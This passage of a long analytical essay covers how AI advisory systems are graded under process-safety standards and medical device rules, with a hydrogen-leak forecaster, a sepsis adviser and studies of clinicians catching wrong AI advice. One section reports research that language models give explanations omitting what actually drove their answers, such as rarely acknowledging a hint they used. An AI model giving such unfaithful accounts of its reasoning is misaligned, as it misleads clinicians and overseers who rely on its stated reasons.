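Usage levels do not depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A neural network that shuts a valve is at A1 whether a burst vessel would kill ten people or spoil a batch of paint. The SIL of the safety function accounts for severity separately, so a class I component in a SIL 3 function has to meet stricter development measures than one in a SIL 1 function. For class II components, developers have to assemble the additional requirements themselves.

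AI at level C or D is outside the safety function, so the function's SIL does not apply to it directly. A learned pressure controller would be at level C whether its process is deadly or harmless, and the difference in severity would appear only in the shutdown system behind it. This is reasonable as long as the shutdown system can detect every dangerous state the controller might cause. If it measures only pressure and the controller can also overheat the contents, the SIL of the pressure shutdown does not cover overheating, and analysts have to assess that hazard separately.

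### The successor document

ISO and IEC are replacing the technical report with a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes them as intended for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The specification was still a draft at the end of June, when Reynolds & Moore, a company with a voting member in the working group, held a webinar on it.

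### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) tried to apply the existing scheme to an advisory function. Their system would help operators fuelling a ship with compressed hydrogen. The gas has no colour or smell and can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. If it leaks into the enclosed space around the ship's tank connections and reaches that concentration, an emergency shutdown system automatically closes the valves and stops the pumps.

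A shutdown is expensive and disruptive. Ordinary sensors show only how much hydrogen is present now, and conventional simulation can predict how a leak will spread, but each run takes hours. The AI system produces a forecast within seconds. When a sensor first detects hydrogen, seven small neural networks use the next ten seconds of readings to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the concentration at each point in the space, with an uncertainty range. If the predicted concentration approaches 4%, the display shows a recommended response, such as slowing the fuelling or turning on ventilation, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

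The team trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released into a channel 5.8 metres long. When the second model was given the true leak rate, its predictions were wrong by 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen on average, which Flehmig and colleagues describe as approaching the sensors' own accuracy of 1 point. In real use the true leak rate is unknown, and when the model used the neural networks' estimate instead, the average error rose to 2.5 points.

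For an operator, it is more relevant that the 2.5-point error is more than half of the 4% limit. Readings in the test set averaged 10%, so errors near the limit may be smaller. The uncertainty ranges were cautious, because those meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 99%. But they were 12.8 points wide on average. A range of that width around a forecast of 8% would run from under 2%, which is too little hydrogen to burn, to over 14%, which is flammable.

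The most worrying errors involve the largest leaks. The data contained few leaks above 1 gram per second, and the neural networks severely underestimated them. The second model then predicts too little hydrogen, so the display is most likely to understate the danger when the leak is worst. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge this, call the work a proof of concept, and rely on the automatic shutdown to limit the consequences of the error.

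### The case for level D

Flehmig and colleagues put the system at level D. The emergency shutdown has its own conventional controller and valves, and the design requires it to meet the necessary SIL without relying on the AI. The AI does not send it commands. If the forecast is wrong, the shutdown still happens when the sensors detect 4%.

This argument is better than it may look. Suppose the analysts who set the SIL assumed operators would never stop a leak in time, so every serious leak would end in an emergency shutdown. Then even if the forecast misled operators every time, the shutdown system could not be needed more often than its designers had allowed for.

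ISO and IEC also assign level C or D to aids such as a simulation that lets a human supervisor see "what if" a particular decision were taken. If any influence on an operator ruled out level D, hardly any useful display could qualify for it.

### The case for level C

The adviser is meant to prevent emergency shutdowns. If it works, there will be fewer demands on the shutdown system, and ISO and IEC give a lower demand rate as their example for level C. Their note on extra risk reduction also fits, since the forecast adds protection to a plant that should be acceptably safe without it.

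The AI could also delay an emergency shutdown. Operators can trigger the shutdown by hand from the control room before the concentration reaches 4%. An operator who would otherwise shut the plant down when the readings climb might wait if the AI's forecast stays at 3%. The automatic shutdown would still follow, but later and with more hydrogen in the space.

The AI and the shutdown system also use the same sensors, so they are not independent protections against a sensor fault. If a sensor reads too low, the AI's forecast will be too low as well, and the operator may get no warning just when the automatic shutdown is late. Copying the readings to the AI need not disturb the shutdown system if the connection carries data only one way.

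Level C fits the adviser better than level D. Flehmig and colleagues make a good case that the AI cannot disable the shutdown system, but level D requires that it have no impact on the safety function, and the forecast is meant to reduce how often that function has to trigger a shutdown.

The choice matters because the levels have different requirements. At level C, the team would have to show that its models belong in class I or II, meet any additional requirements, and stop the models from learning in service. The design already covers some of this work with a check on incoming data and a monitor for unfamiliar conditions. At level D, the team could replace the Gaussian process with a class III model that nobody knows how to assure. The table would require no further evidence about that model's forecasts, even though operators would be acting on them.

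### Alarm response as a protection layer

Whichever level is right, the plant's owners might want to use the forecast to justify buying a less demanding shutdown system. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard in the IEC 61508 family, has a procedure for this. After identifying the hazards, analysts allocate the necessary risk reduction among protection layers, such as an alarm with an operator who responds to it, an automatic shutdown, and a relief valve. Each layer lowers the frequency of the accident, and the SIL of the automatic shutdown depends on how much risk reduction is still needed after counting the other layers.

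Analysts generally count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer only if the alarm is independent of the cause of the problem and of the other layers. The operator must also have a specific action to take, training in it, and enough time to do it, commonly at least ten minutes.

Even when all these conditions hold, the credit is limited. According to *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Norwegian risk consultancy DNV, the standards recommend a maximum risk reduction factor of 10 for a barrier that a person has to activate. This means analysts should assume that the response fails at least one time in ten.

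Suppose a leak big enough to reach 4% happens once every 4 years, and people will tolerate a dangerous build-up of gas once in 10,000 years. With no credit for the operators, the shutdown system's probability of failure can be at most 4/10,000, or 0.0004, which is SIL 3. The maximum credit for an alarm is a factor of 10, which raises the limit to 0.004, or SIL 2. If a supplier claimed that its AI let operators stop 99 leaks in 100, the same calculation would give 0.04, or SIL 1. But because the credit is capped at 10, the AI can lower the required SIL by only one level, however accurate its forecasts are.

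An advantage of this limit is that it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how accurate the AI is or how well people will use it. It may seem too strict for a forecasting tool, since an earlier warning gives operators more time and lack of time is a common reason for their failure. But ISO and IEC warn that a human supervisor may not reduce risk enough and may even add to it. In their example, a driver who does not know that the road is icy cannot understand why an automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

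The hydrogen adviser probably would not justify a claim of even a tenfold risk reduction. In the experiments, the concentration climbed for about 50 to 100 seconds before levelling off, and the AI spends the first ten seconds estimating the leak rate. An operator would have little more than a minute to read the forecast, decide and get the ventilation running, and less if the gas reached 4% early in the climb. A larger space might fill more slowly, but the shared sensors would still count against the claim. The owners can use the forecast to avoid some shutdowns, but they should still buy the SIL 3 system.

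SIL 1 also begins at a factor of 10, so AI advisers mostly fall at or below the lowest level that IEC 61508 defines. Engineers working on TS 22440 disagree about how strictly to treat AI in this range. In a mailing-list post titled *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, reported that some people want only light rules below SIL 1. He was more cautious, because some developers put data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wanted these developers at least to manage their requirements and versions properly and to provide solid proof that the concept works.

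That modest demand suits the hydrogen adviser well. Full SIL 1 development would be hard to justify for a tool that the shutdown system backs up. But a requirement to forecast large leaks correctly, and a test of whether the adviser did so, would have made the underestimates a defect to fix before installation.

### Advisory and planning tools as safety-related systems

IEC 61508 reserves the term "safety-related system" for systems that engineers designate to perform safety functions. Markussen and colleagues, writing for Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, use the term much more broadly to include control systems, advisory tools, software that plans drilling or maintenance, and tools that monitor equipment condition, because wrong information from any of these can lead to a decision that causes an accident. The hydrogen adviser would be safety-related under this definition even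 if ISO and IEC's scheme put it at level D.

Maintenance software shows why the broader definition is useful. DNV warns that companies may use continuous monitoring by an advisory tool as an argument for testing equipment less often. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing until the next test or the next emergency, and on average the fault stays hidden for half the interval between tests. For a single valve,

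average probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden failures × test interval ÷ 2

If the valve sticks once in 1,000 years and technicians test it every year, the probability that it is stuck when needed is 0.0005, within the SIL 3 band. If they accept an AI tool's advice to test it every four years, the probability rises to 0.002, which meets only SIL 2. The longer interval would be harmless if the AI reliably detected sticking valves, but the AI would then be replacing the skipped tests and would need evidence strong enough for that role.

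A sandbox would not protect the valve, because the tool's advice affects it through the maintenance schedule, as with the nuclear plant's cooling pump. An analyst who traces which decisions use the advice, as well as where the data goes, would put the tool at level C, or at A2 if the safety system depends on it to find faults. In nuclear practice, analysts reach a similar result by identifying which manual actions depend on the information.

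DNV's broad definition covers more of the tools that matter but does not grade them. Markussen and colleagues say the effort to qualify AI must be proportional to how critical the system is. They also report that few established standards exist for advisory and planning systems, and that the petroleum industry imposes strict integrity requirements only on independent barriers. A company could therefore accept that its maintenance planner is safety-related and still find no rule for how much evidence the planner needs.

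Norwegian petroleum rules rely on those barriers to stop a failure from becoming an accident, whatever its cause. For this to work with AI, something outside the AI has to detect the dangerous state. DNV regards detection as the main difficulty in many uses, especially where a person has to do it, because a model may raise no alarm in a situation missing from its training data. The operator then has to notice from other readings that something is wrong. Markussen and colleagues think that understanding the process deeply usually helps more with this than understanding the AI. Even an expert may miss a small deviation, which is dangerous if the plant runs close to its limits.

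They suggest that adding AI to an advisory function may require replacing a manually activated safeguard with an automatic one. That could mean adding new sensors and more complicated shutdown logic, so a cheap advisory tool may need an expensive safety system. The hydrogen design already has an automatic shutdown. The maintenance planner has no equivalent, because a pressure sensor can detect a dangerous rise in pressure but not whether the valve will close.

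## Medical software: when advice to a clinician is regulated

Unlike DNV, medical regulators grade advisory software. They have had to, because much medical software only produces information, such as a reading of a scan, a risk estimate or a suggested drug. The law generally treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and the manufacturer must meet set requirements before selling it. Regulators disagree about how far to relax those requirements when a clinician makes the final decision.

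### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, set out a common scheme in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It uses two scales to grade software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

One scale is the seriousness of the patient's condition. A condition is critical when accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious when mistakes could lead to unnecessary procedures or lasting harm, but treatment is not normally urgent. It is non-serious when it progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

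The other scale is the role of the software's output. Software that treats or diagnoses either identifies the disease or delivers therapy, for instance through another device, and someone acts on its output immediately or soon. Software that drives clinical management guides the next step by helping with treatment or diagnosis, or by picking out early signs of disease. Software that informs clinical management lists options or gathers information, and nobody needs to act on its output soon.

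| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive management | Inform management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV covers software with the greatest impact on patients. It includes software that only displays a result, such as a program that analyzes brain scans to show a doctor which of the two main kinds of stroke a patient is having. The two kinds need opposite treatments, so a wrong result could kill the patient.

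Small differences in what a manufacturer claims can change the category. IMDRF assigns category IV to software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant. Software that monitors the lesion to supplement the other information a doctor uses for the same diagnosis is in category III, although a hurried doctor might rely equally on both kinds of software.

Both scales of the matrix also allow for human response. IMDRF counts a condition as serious rather than critical partly because the user has time to detect a wrong recommendation, and it counts output as informing partly because no immediate action follows. A slower decision can therefore lower the category twice. IMDRF relies less on the response of users without medical training, so it counts a serious condition as critical when they use the software without a specialist's support.

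IMDRF attached no legal requirements to the categories. It also decided that the transparency of the software's inputs should not affect the category, although it listed transparency among the factors that affect patient safety.

### What IMDRF added in 2025

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) puts more emphasis on transparency and recommends that manufacturers describe whether users can evaluate the software's logic fully, partly or not at all. It also distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. Non-autonomous software helps a user decide. Supervised software affects care without approval of each output, but a user can step in. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in some cases, for example by filtering out normal scans and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Autonomous software affects care with no user involved.

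The new document covers all medical device software, including software inside hardware. It does not replace the matrix, although the European pharmaceutical industry federation, EFPIA (2024), reported that some readers of the draft thought it did. It also does not convert the new descriptions into grades. IMDRF considers that regulators may reasonably put the same software in different categories.

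As in nuclear and military practice, manufacturers should categorise software before taking any safeguards into account. IMDRF also suggests assuming that the software will fail, by setting its probability of failure to 1.

### The American exclusion

The United States made reviewability a legal test. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded clinical decision support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is also the source of the examples below.

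| Criterion | Software that can meet it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors | Uses one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Displays or analyses medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Works from the scan itself, which also fails criterion 1 |
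| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for arthritis | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Lets the professional review the basis independently, so as not to rely primarily on the recommendation | Ranks chemotherapy drugs and supplies the studies and the reasons for the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies |

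Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so FDA does not review it before sale. Developers can decide for themselves whether their product qualifies.

None of the criteria depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can go unregulated, although it would probably be in IMDRF's category III, while a program that counts white blood cells in slide images is a device, although IMDRF lists a very similar program in category I. Criterion 1 might make sense as a rough test of whether a doctor can check the output, since nobody can reconstruct a genetic sequence by eye. But it also covers software that highlights a lump on an X-ray, which a radiologist can check by looking.

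For criterion 4, FDA recommends telling the user what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are missing. In one example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

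Software that supports urgent decisions also fails criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and says it increases under time pressure. The rule is sound, but regulators can disagree about which decisions are urgent. FDA and IMDRF both describe an insulin calculator in nearly identical words, but FDA calls the decision time-critical and IMDRF says it normally is not.

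### What changed in 2026

FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The 2022 version it replaced required software to offer more than one option, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails criterion 3, but FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria.

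One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble. FDA would still regulate this second kind of software if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

Under the old rule, if only one antibiotic would work, a developer could avoid regulation by adding a worse one to the list. The new rule removes that incentive, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". The developer must judge whether there is only one acceptable treatment, and the software may get that same question wrong. The software also remains a device in law, and because the guidance is not binding, FDA could change its policy without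 a change in the statute.

FDA has also withdrawn its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The withdrawal took effect on 7 January, but the version reissued three weeks later still lists that guidance among FDA's existing policies.

### Europe's Rule 11

European law has no equivalent exclusion. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from a group representing the member states, treats software that recommends diagnoses or treatments for individual patients as a medical device. Software that only runs a simple search of a library or patient records does not qualify as a medical device.

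Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation then sets the class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. MDCG interprets these harms as the ones that are reasonably likely if the software's information is wrong. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product, and class III products get the closest scrutiny.

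Rule 11 does not mention whether the clinician can review the basis for the software's advice. Taken literally, it does not lower the software's class when a human decides how to act on that advice. But MDCG says the rule was meant to mirror IMDRF's matrix, which does take the human's role into account, and MDCG's guidance includes a table matching the two schemes. In the 2019 edition, the table suggested class III for software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition, class IIb for software that drives its management, and class IIa for software that only informs it. So if software could contribute to a death, its manufacturer may find that the rule puts it in class III while the table suggests class IIb.

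In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an EU evaluation had found that the rules sometimes caused "unnecessary up-classification". The law firm Gleiss Lutz reads the new wording as making class I the general starting point, but Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will remain in at least class IIa. The EU AI Act also applies to many of these products.

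### An adviser for suspected sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads a patient's record and recommends treatment to a doctor.

In the first case, the patient arrived last night, has had a first dose of a broad antibiotic and is stable. The AI recommends which antibiotic to continue with, and the doctor has an hour before the morning round to read the laboratory report, the allergy record and the hospital's guideline.

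Under American law, this version could be excluded from the definition of a device. It meets criterion 1 if it uses individual test results but not hourly heart-rate readings, which FDA treats as a pattern. It meets criterion 3 if it offers a list of suitable antibiotics. If it names only one, and no other is clinically appropriate, it is a device, but FDA would not enforce the device requirements. It meets criterion 4 if the doctor can see the basis for the recommendation.

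In the second case, the patient has just arrived with falling blood pressure. The AI recommends an antibiotic, fluids and a drug to raise the pressure, and the doctor has to start treatment almost immediately. This version fails criterion 4 because the decision is urgent, so it is a device. FDA also says that software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device.

| Scheme | Time to review | Emergency |
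|---|---|---|
| IMDRF matrix | III | III, or IV if the AI also makes the diagnosis |
| American law | Not a device if it meets all four criteria | Device |
| EU Rule 11, taken literally | Class III | Class III |
| EU guidance table, 2019 edition | Class IIb | Class IIb, or III if the AI also makes the diagnosis |

The European result barely changes, because a wrong antibiotic could kill either patient. If the AI controlled the drip as a closed-loop system, it would also be in class III. Rule 11, taken literally, can therefore put advice in the same class as automatic action, as the American military standard does for some urgent warnings.

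The American result changes completely. Some difference is justified, because the morning doctor has time to notice that the recommended drug conflicts with the laboratory report. But developers usually sell software for a type of use, and the time available varies from patient to patient. If the hospital starts using the morning adviser in its emergency department, doctors there won't have time to review its advice, although the developer's label may still describe an unhurried decision.

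### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A language model can easily appear to meet criterion 4. If a clinician asks why it chose an antibiotic, it will give a fluent explanation that cites the patient's test results. But the model generates that explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the choice.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave plausible reasons for the choice but almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic researchers found a similar problem in 2025 in models that write out their reasoning before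 answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint hidden in the question, it acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but a developer who relies on a model's explanations would have to show that the model it sells does.

A doctor can sometimes independently review an AI's recommendation even when its explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the AI recommends an antibiotic, and its explanation is that the laboratory found bacteria sensitive to it and the patient has no relevant allergy. The doctor can check both facts and compare the choice with the guideline. If the facts are correct and the choice fits the guideline, the recommendation is well supported, even if the model arrived at it some other way.

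The review is weaker when the explanation leaves something out. Suppose the admitting doctor writes "probably pneumonia" in the note, and the model recommends a drug for pneumonia because of that guess. Its explanation cites a cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray report, which are both real, but the infection is in the urinary tract and the explanation omits the urine test. The doctor checks the stated reasons, finds them all true, and takes the output as a second opinion, although the model has only repeated the guess in the note.

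Under FDA's guidance, the inputs should include everything material, and the user should understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A strict reader could conclude that a language model cannot meet criterion 4, because neither its developer nor the doctor can trace that logic. The statute is more lenient, since its test is whether the developer intends the software to enable independent review. FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can actually carry out that review.

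That is a weak basis for removing all device requirements. Boeing also intended pilots to correct an MCAS failure. A better test would give clinicians realistic cases that include some wrong but well-explained recommendations, and count how many of those they catch. Developers could also check the explanations by changing the cited facts and running the model again. If an explanation cites an allergy as the reason for avoiding penicillin, but the model still avoids it after the allergy is deleted from the record, the allergy did not determine the recommendation. Conventional software could display the relevant laboratory results and guideline passages beside the recommendation, so that the model does not select all the evidence the doctor sees.

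Both legal systems classify software mainly by its manufacturer's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot that its developer never offered for medical use might therefore not count as a medical device in either system, even if a doctor asks it about sepsis. Its advice could be just as consequential as that of regulated software.

### Faster access or closer examination

Supporters of the exclusion want useful tools to reach clinicians sooner. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote FDA Commissioner Makary's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), expects the revision to let more products reach the market without prior review. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that FDA was adding conditions Congress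 never wrote.

Their case is strongest for software that does what a reference book does. Doctors consult textbooks and guidelines that don't need FDA approval, and a program that finds the right page faster is unlikely to make their care less safe. A long review could also delay software updates when a guideline changes. An official evaluation of the EU's device rules gives their case some support. It found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service.

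The opposing view is that excluded software can influence life-and-death decisions without anyone outside the company checking how often it is wrong. Unlike device makers, makers of excluded software don't have to report harm to FDA, so errors may stay hidden after sale. FDA issued the 2026 revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size.

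Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic without FDA review by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. The study shows that hospitals can adopt a poor tool widely before anyone publishes an independent test. It is not evidence that software meeting the four criteria performs badly, because such an alert is a device under the current guidance.

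The critics have the better argument about advice that could kill a patient. American law rightly considers whether a clinician can check a recommendation, but it then removes the requirements altogether without anyone having to demonstrate that check. Rule 11, taken literally, has the opposite fault, since making advice easier to check doesn't lower its class. Regulators could adopt a compromise based on the process industry's limit on credit for an operator's response, lowering software by one class if trials showed that clinicians reliably caught its errors. The morning antibiotic adviser might then move from class III to IIb, where a notified body would still examine it, while the emergency adviser would stay in class III.

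## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

The case for grading advice more leniently than action depends on how often people catch the advice when it is wrong. If an adviser is wrong with probability p, and its users catch a share c of the wrong advice, the probability of a wrong action is

p × (1 − c)

Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice once in 200 cases and its users catch nine errors in ten. A wrong action then follows once in 2,000 cases, so a system in the SIL 2 band meets a SIL 3 target when combined with its users. Each SIL covers a factor of ten, so lowering a grade by one level requires c, the share of errors caught, to be at least 0.9, and lowering it by two levels requires 0.99. The process industry limits the credit given for an operator to the equivalent of a c of at most 0.9. Boeing in effect assumed a c of 1 when it graded MCAS.

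### Which cases to count

Researchers have to measure c on the cases where the adviser is wrong, because average results can look excellent even when c is poor. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI support raised a standard measure of the readers' diagnostic accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0%. But readers followed the AI 70% of the time when it missed an abnormality and 76% of the time when it reported one that wasn't there.

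Dividing by all cases also overstates how often people catch wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that specialists judging the share of tumour cells in tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so this does not mean the specialists caught 93% of the wrong advice. In a lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), doctors adopted a harmful AI error in only 0.2% of observations. This is good evidence that the doctors and the AI worked well together, but it does not give c either.

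### Early evidence of automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed such lapses to how people divide their attention.

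Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

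### Doctors who stopped unsafe doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a simulated intensive care ward in London. In the experiment, 38 intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and could revise the choice. Finally, the doctor said whether to stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

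The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI, and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their success came from general caution.

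These conditions were close to the best case for catching wrong advice, because the errors were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Eye-tracking showed that the doctors looked longer at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but not at its explanations or at the patient's monitor and chart. They may have been comparing the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen, which works less well when the error is subtle. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse also argued for following the AI, and two doctors, both junior, gave in.

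Smaller errors are harder to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the two-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. A small error can still be dangerous, as when a recommended dose is plausible for most patients but not for one with failing kidneys.

### Doctors who kept or gave up a right answer

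Errors that an AI makes on its own are a more realistic test than planted ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

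The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor had started with the right answer in 48 of those and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and never switched to the right one. So the doctors finished with the right answer in about a third of the cases where the advice was wrong.

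Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought a cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no passage supported it. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not deliberately vary the quality of the citations, so the doctors may have found support where they already doubted their own answer. Still, the result casts some doubt on the American rule that exempts software if a doctor can independently review the basis for its advice, because these doctors did review the sources, and a source on the right topic could still lead them to the wrong answer.

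The formula p × (1 − c) also omits errors people make when they don't follow correct advice. Of the doctors' 128 final errors, 67 occurred when CORA was right and the doctor rejected its answer or failed to adopt it. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, more often than the doctors who used it. An analyst who gives credit for human response should subtract the errors people make by not following correct advice.

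### Wrong without being persuaded

People can miss an AI's error without deferring to the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 clinicians trained in treating severe injuries, 34 of whom provided usable results. They listened to a report on each of 12 simulated children, which lasted a minute and a half on average, and then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. For six of the children, an AI display ended with recommendations on both questions, and the researchers had made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

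The clinicians often moved on before a recommendation appeared, but they saw 71 wrong recommendations. Their final answer was right in 36 of those cases. Only two clinicians switched from a right answer to the wrong one recommended, so automation bias explains little of the failure. In 26 cases, the clinician had already chosen the same wrong answer that the AI recommended. The researchers had picked borderline cases, on which the clinicians were right only about 56% of the time without AI.

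| Trial | Wrong recommendations seen | Share caught | Wrong actions reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, doctor alone | 76 | 83% | 6 |
| Festor and colleagues, counting calls for senior help | 76 | 92% | 12 |
| *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* | 71 | 51% | 2 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 92 | 34% | 1.5 |

Only one of these results reaches the factor of ten that one SIL requires. In that result, every call for senior help counts as a catch, and the margin of error runs from 86% to 98%, so the true share of wrong advice caught could be below the required 90%.

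People and AI also tend to make errors on the same cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, the doctors could see suggestions from a commercial AI assistant, whose maker employs one of the study's authors. The assistant's errors arose naturally. When doctors could see its suggestions and it was wrong, their first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations. But when the assistant ran unseen in the background, doctors independently made the same error in 19 of 47.

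The gap between 57% and 40% suggests that seeing the suggestion did some harm, although it could be due to chance. The 40% matters more for grading. An engineer who measured these doctors' average accuracy and assumed that their mistakes were independent of the AI's would overestimate how often they catch its errors, because misleading symptoms mislead both the doctors and the AI.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. These doctors ranked the right diagnosis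 first 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the others. If the errors reduced accuracy only in those three cases, the doctors were right in about 62% of them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so those who saw the bad advice may have caught a smaller share of the errors.

### People who improved on the AI

People and AI can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection cases for legal defects. Half of them saw an AI's verdict on each legal requirement, with quotations from the court file that they could open and check. Their accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher than the other students', they took a quarter less time, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. On whether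 a claim was too old to bring, the AI alone was right in 87% of cases, unaided students in 78%, and students with the AI in 88%.

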